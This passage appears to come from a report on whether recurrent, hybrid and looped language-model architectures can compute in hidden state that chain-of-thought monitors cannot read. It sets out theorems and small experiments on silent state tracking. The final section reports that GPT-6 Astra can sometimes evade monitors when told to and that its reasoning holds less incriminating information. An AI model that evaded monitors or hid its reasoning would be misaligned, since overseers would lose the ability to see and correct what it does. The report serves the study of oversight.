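Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, built the doubled version into a 7-billion-parameter model at the Allen Institute for AI. They note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 use the ordinary version, which has the same limitation on the light switch as Mamba. A developer could therefore let these designs track more without writing it out by changing one factor in the update and training a new model. A design called DeltaProduct goes further by applying several delta updates per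 token, and its state tracking improves with the number of updates, according to Steifer (2026) in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. Grazzi and colleagues prove that models with enough such updates can imitate any machine that has a fixed number of possible states.

### Tests of silent calculation

These results concern what a model could compute, not whether it would do so while writing an unrelated chain of thought. A small experiment with four-layer models addresses that question more directly. The models read words such as "two" and "double" and wrote out running answers to a visible task, counting letters modulo 5. At the same time, they had to use the words as instructions for changing a second, hidden number, also modulo 5, which they could write only at the end.

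Mamba learned shorter hidden tasks than the transformer. Its recurrence updates each channel separately, so if one channel represents "the number is 2" and another "the number is 4", the word "double" can't move the value from the first to the second. Mamba solved the hidden task after the researcher modified it to let the channels mix. This modified version did slightly better without a nonlinear function in the recurrence, which fits the theory that a linear update is enough if it can mix the state's contents. Transformers needed about three more layers for each extra hidden step.

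The models were tiny and had only one artificial task, so the experiment doesn't show how often large models would learn to do this. Mixing all the channels was also too slow for practical use. But the delta rule, which mixes the contents of a state in a more limited way, needs less compute, and companies now use it in some of their largest models.

Steifer proves that a hybrid can sometimes solve a task without the written reasoning a transformer would need. In the task, the model reads a string of bits, then a position. It must return the bit at that position, flipped if the string has an odd number of ones. For the string 1, 0, 1, 1 and the second position, the bit is 0 and the string has three ones, so the answer is 1.

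| Model | What it needs to answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers | No written steps |
| Attention layers only, with a fixed number of layers | Written steps that increase as a power of the text's length |
| Gated DeltaNet layers only | A state with about as many bits as the string, however much the model writes |

In the hybrid, the recurrent layer tracks whether the number of ones is odd, and attention looks up the chosen bit. The proof uses fixed rules for rounding and presents each bit as two tokens, which lets a Qwen-type layer do the tracking. Steifer compares the task to listing all the events that happened while a user was logged in. A hybrid's answer can therefore depend on a running tally that a monitor reading its text would not see. But keeping a tally is much simpler than making a plan, and the theorem doesn't show that hybrids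 can plan without writing the plan down.

### More expressive states and more hidden steps

Developers have good reasons to make recurrent states more expressive. *Olmo Hybrid* argues that an architecture should be able to represent as many realistic problems as possible while remaining practical to train. Its model matched a comparable transformer's score on the MMLU exam with 49 per cent less training text. The model replaced three quarters of the attention layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the doubled erasing step. The result still gives other companies a reason to try the design, whatever its effect on oversight.

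Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, explain what limits this trend. Companies train on long texts by processing many tokens at once, and they can do that only if a shallow circuit computes the recurrence. The table shows what each kind of layer can do on texts of every length with a fixed number of layers, assuming standard conjectures:

| Kind of layer | Follow shuffled cups | Multiply a long series of 3 × 3 matrices | Follow links through an ordered network | Growth of depth with text length $T$ |
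|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention or Mamba | No | No | No | $\log T$ |
| Delta rule with doubled erasing | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly faster than $\log T$ |
| Nonlinear recurrence | Yes | Yes | Yes | $(\log T)^2$ or faster |

The last column gives the depth of the shallowest known circuits for small networks, which is why the nonlinear entry is so much lower than the 1.57 million steps above. Those circuits would be far too large to build for a network 2,560 numbers wide. Even on this generous measure, a nonlinear recurrence needs 16 to 20 times the depth of a transformer on texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, while a linear one needs about three times the depth.

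The experiments mostly agreed with the table. The researchers trained small models on networks with up to 100 points and tested them on up to 300. Only the nonlinear model stayed nearly perfect at following links. On matrix multiplication, DeltaNet and the nonlinear model both did well on longer series, while Mamba and the transformer did worse.

Developers prefer linear updates because they can train them quickly, but linearity also helps overseers by keeping unwritten chains of reasoning short. This protection may weaken. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that recurrence becomes more practical as companies spend more of their computing budget on reinforcement learning. During this training, a model generates its own text one token at a time, so processing many tokens at once matters less.

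### Recurrence across layers

Looped transformers are also called "recurrent", but they pass the same token through a block of layers several times before writing anything, and they carry no extra state from one token to the next. Their depth rises with the number of loops, so running the 64-layer transformer twice per token would give about 10,500 steps. Depth becomes far larger if an early loop on a new token can read what a late loop produced on an earlier token, because depth then grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues point to a proposed version that allows this by having all the loops share one KV cache.

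Looping caused a public dispute in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, answered that OpenAI might still be able to increase the number of loops later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought includes less information that would incriminate it, and the model can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to, though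 OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in code. Pachocki had already said that monitoring was becoming more difficult for reasons unrelated to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think greater depth may have contributed.
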